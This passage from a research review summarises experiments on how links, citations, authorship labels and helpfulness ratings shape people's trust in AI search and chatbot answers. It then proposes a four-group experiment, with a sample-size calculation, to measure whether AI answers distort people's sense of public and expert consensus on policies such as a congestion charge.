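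Li and Aral (2025), in *Human Trust in AI Search*, ran a much larger test with 4,927 people representative of US adults. Participants read AI search answers to nine queries, including several about policy. Links increased trust, and broken or invented links did so as much as valid ones. The increase was significant for inflation, police oversight and jobs replaced by AI, but not for gun control, immigration, healthcare or taxes. Coloured highlighting of uncertain passages lowered trust, but by less when confident passages were highlighted too.

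Links to real sources can still help people reject wrong answers. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025), 308 Americans answered eight factual questions, such as whether more than two-thirds of South America's population lives in Brazil. A fictional chatbot gave them answers, half of which were wrong. When its answer was a single sentence, adding three real sources cut agreement with wrong answers from 78.2% to 68.2% and raised agreement with right ones from 67.2% to 73.4%.

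The benefit was smaller when the chatbot explained its answer, as chatbots usually do. Sources then cut agreement with wrong answers from 82.8% to 76.9%. Of the 308 participants, 189 never opened a source. For one-sentence answers, sources made participants more confident in their final answers even when the chatbot was wrong.

The links in this experiment generally led to accurate, relevant information, so readers who opened them could correct a mistake. To correct a mistaken belief about consensus, they would need a link to a poll or an expert survey. Six links to opinion columns might make the resident trust the answer more without showing what people in the city think.

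### Labels that describe the author

*Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (Gallegos, Shani and colleagues, 2025) tested whether people discount a message when they know that AI wrote it. The researchers had GPT-4o write arguments for four policies, such as paying college athletes, and showed one argument to each of 1,601 Americans. Some participants saw a label saying that an expert AI model wrote the message, others saw one saying that a human policy expert wrote it, and the rest saw no label.

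The messages raised support by an average of 9.7 points on a 100-point scale. Adding the AI label changed that effect by only 0.1 points, give or take about 1.8. Participants had noticed the label, since 95% of those who saw it believed it. But calling the model an "expert" may have offset some distrust, and the messages were one-sided advocacy rather than replies to a user's question.

Chatbot users already know they are reading AI output, so an AI label would give them little new information. Like the label Axios added to its story about simulated Americans, it would indicate how the text was produced but not whether anyone had counted people's opinions.

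Li and Aral also showed participants the same text as either an AI answer or an ordinary search result. People were less willing to share it when they thought it came from AI. They also trusted it slightly less, but that difference did not hold up in one of the researchers' checks. Google's explanation of how its AI search works had no effect on trust on average. The explanation mentioned "high quality web results", so it was partly an advertisement, and we can't infer from it how a plain warning would affect trust.

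Another of their labels gave the percentage of users who had supposedly found the answer helpful. The researchers chose these percentages at random, and people trusted answers labelled 65% to 95% more than answers labelled 5% to 35%. A hurried reader who sees "88% of users found this helpful" under a favourable answer about the congestion charge might misremember it as meaning that 88% of people support the charge.

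None of these studies tested a display of several viewpoints. The experiment in which 83 people prepared for an online discussion did include a balanced chatbot, but it measured trust and people's own opinions.

### Measuring perceived consensus

The table lists what the researchers varied and measured.

| Study | What varied | Main measures |
|---|---|---|
| Kim and colleagues | Expressions of doubt | Agreement with the AI, trust, accuracy |
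| Wu and colleagues | Detail and confidence | People's own beliefs, which side they thought the AI took |
| DeVerna and colleagues | AI and human fact-checks | Belief in headlines, willingness to share them |
| Ding and colleagues | Citations | Trust, checking of citations |
| *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* | Sources and explanations | Agreement with the AI, accuracy, confidence |
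| Li and Aral | Links, highlighting, labels and user ratings | Trust, willingness to share |
| Gallegos and colleagues | Labels naming the author | Support for policies, judged accuracy, willingness to share |

None of these studies asked participants what most people or most experts think. *LLMs struggle to simulate human belief updates in controlled environments* (2026) describes an experiment in which people read Reddit comments on topics such as weight-loss drugs, gave their own view and then judged what the general public thinks. Researchers could easily ask the same question after people read a chatbot's answer.

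They would also need a group that sees no answer, because even a verdict without an explanation has an effect. In *Right, No Matter Why* (Sergeeva, Sergeeva and colleagues, 2023), 300 Americans rated ten health statements before and after an AI system called each one likely to be true or false. Half the verdicts were wrong, but among people who got no explanation, 43% to 67% moved their rating towards the verdict, depending on the statement.

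A suitable experiment would randomly assign people to one of four groups:

- no answer;
- a bare answer, such as "Yes, a congestion charge is a good idea";
- the same answer with a generic caveat, such as "AI can make mistakes";
- the same answer with a sourced figure, such as "In a city poll this spring, 56% of residents supported it".

Everyone would then estimate how many out of 100 members of the public and how many out of 100 experts support the policy. The researchers would compare these estimates with the results of a public poll and an expert survey that used the same wording. They should also ask people for their own views, since someone persuaded by the answer may then expect others to agree.

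People who have just read "56%" can repeat it, so their accurate estimate of public support would prove little. Their estimate of expert support would be more revealing, because the answer gives no figure for experts. If they also put expert support at 56%, they have confused the public with experts.

The average error could hide important changes. Suppose public support is 56% for one policy and 90% for another, and readers of bare answers estimate 75% for both. Their errors are 19 and 15 points, an average of 17. If a caveat lowers both estimates to 60%, the errors become 4 and 30 points, but the average is still 17. The caveat has mostly corrected the first estimate but created false balance on the second policy, so the researchers should report each question separately.

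Half the people in each group that sees an answer should read "no" instead of "yes". If readers of "yes" estimate much higher public support than readers of "no", the answer has affected what they think other people believe. A good caveat would narrow that gap. Suppose people's estimates have a standard deviation of 20 points and each person gives one. To have an 80% chance of detecting a caveat that narrows the gap by 5 points, at the usual 5% significance level, the researchers would need

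4 × 20² × (1.96 + 0.84)² / 5² ≈ 500 people

for each version of the answer. With three kinds of answer, each in a "yes" and a "no" version, that makes about 3,000 people plus the group that sees no answer, which is still fewer than Li and Aral recruited.
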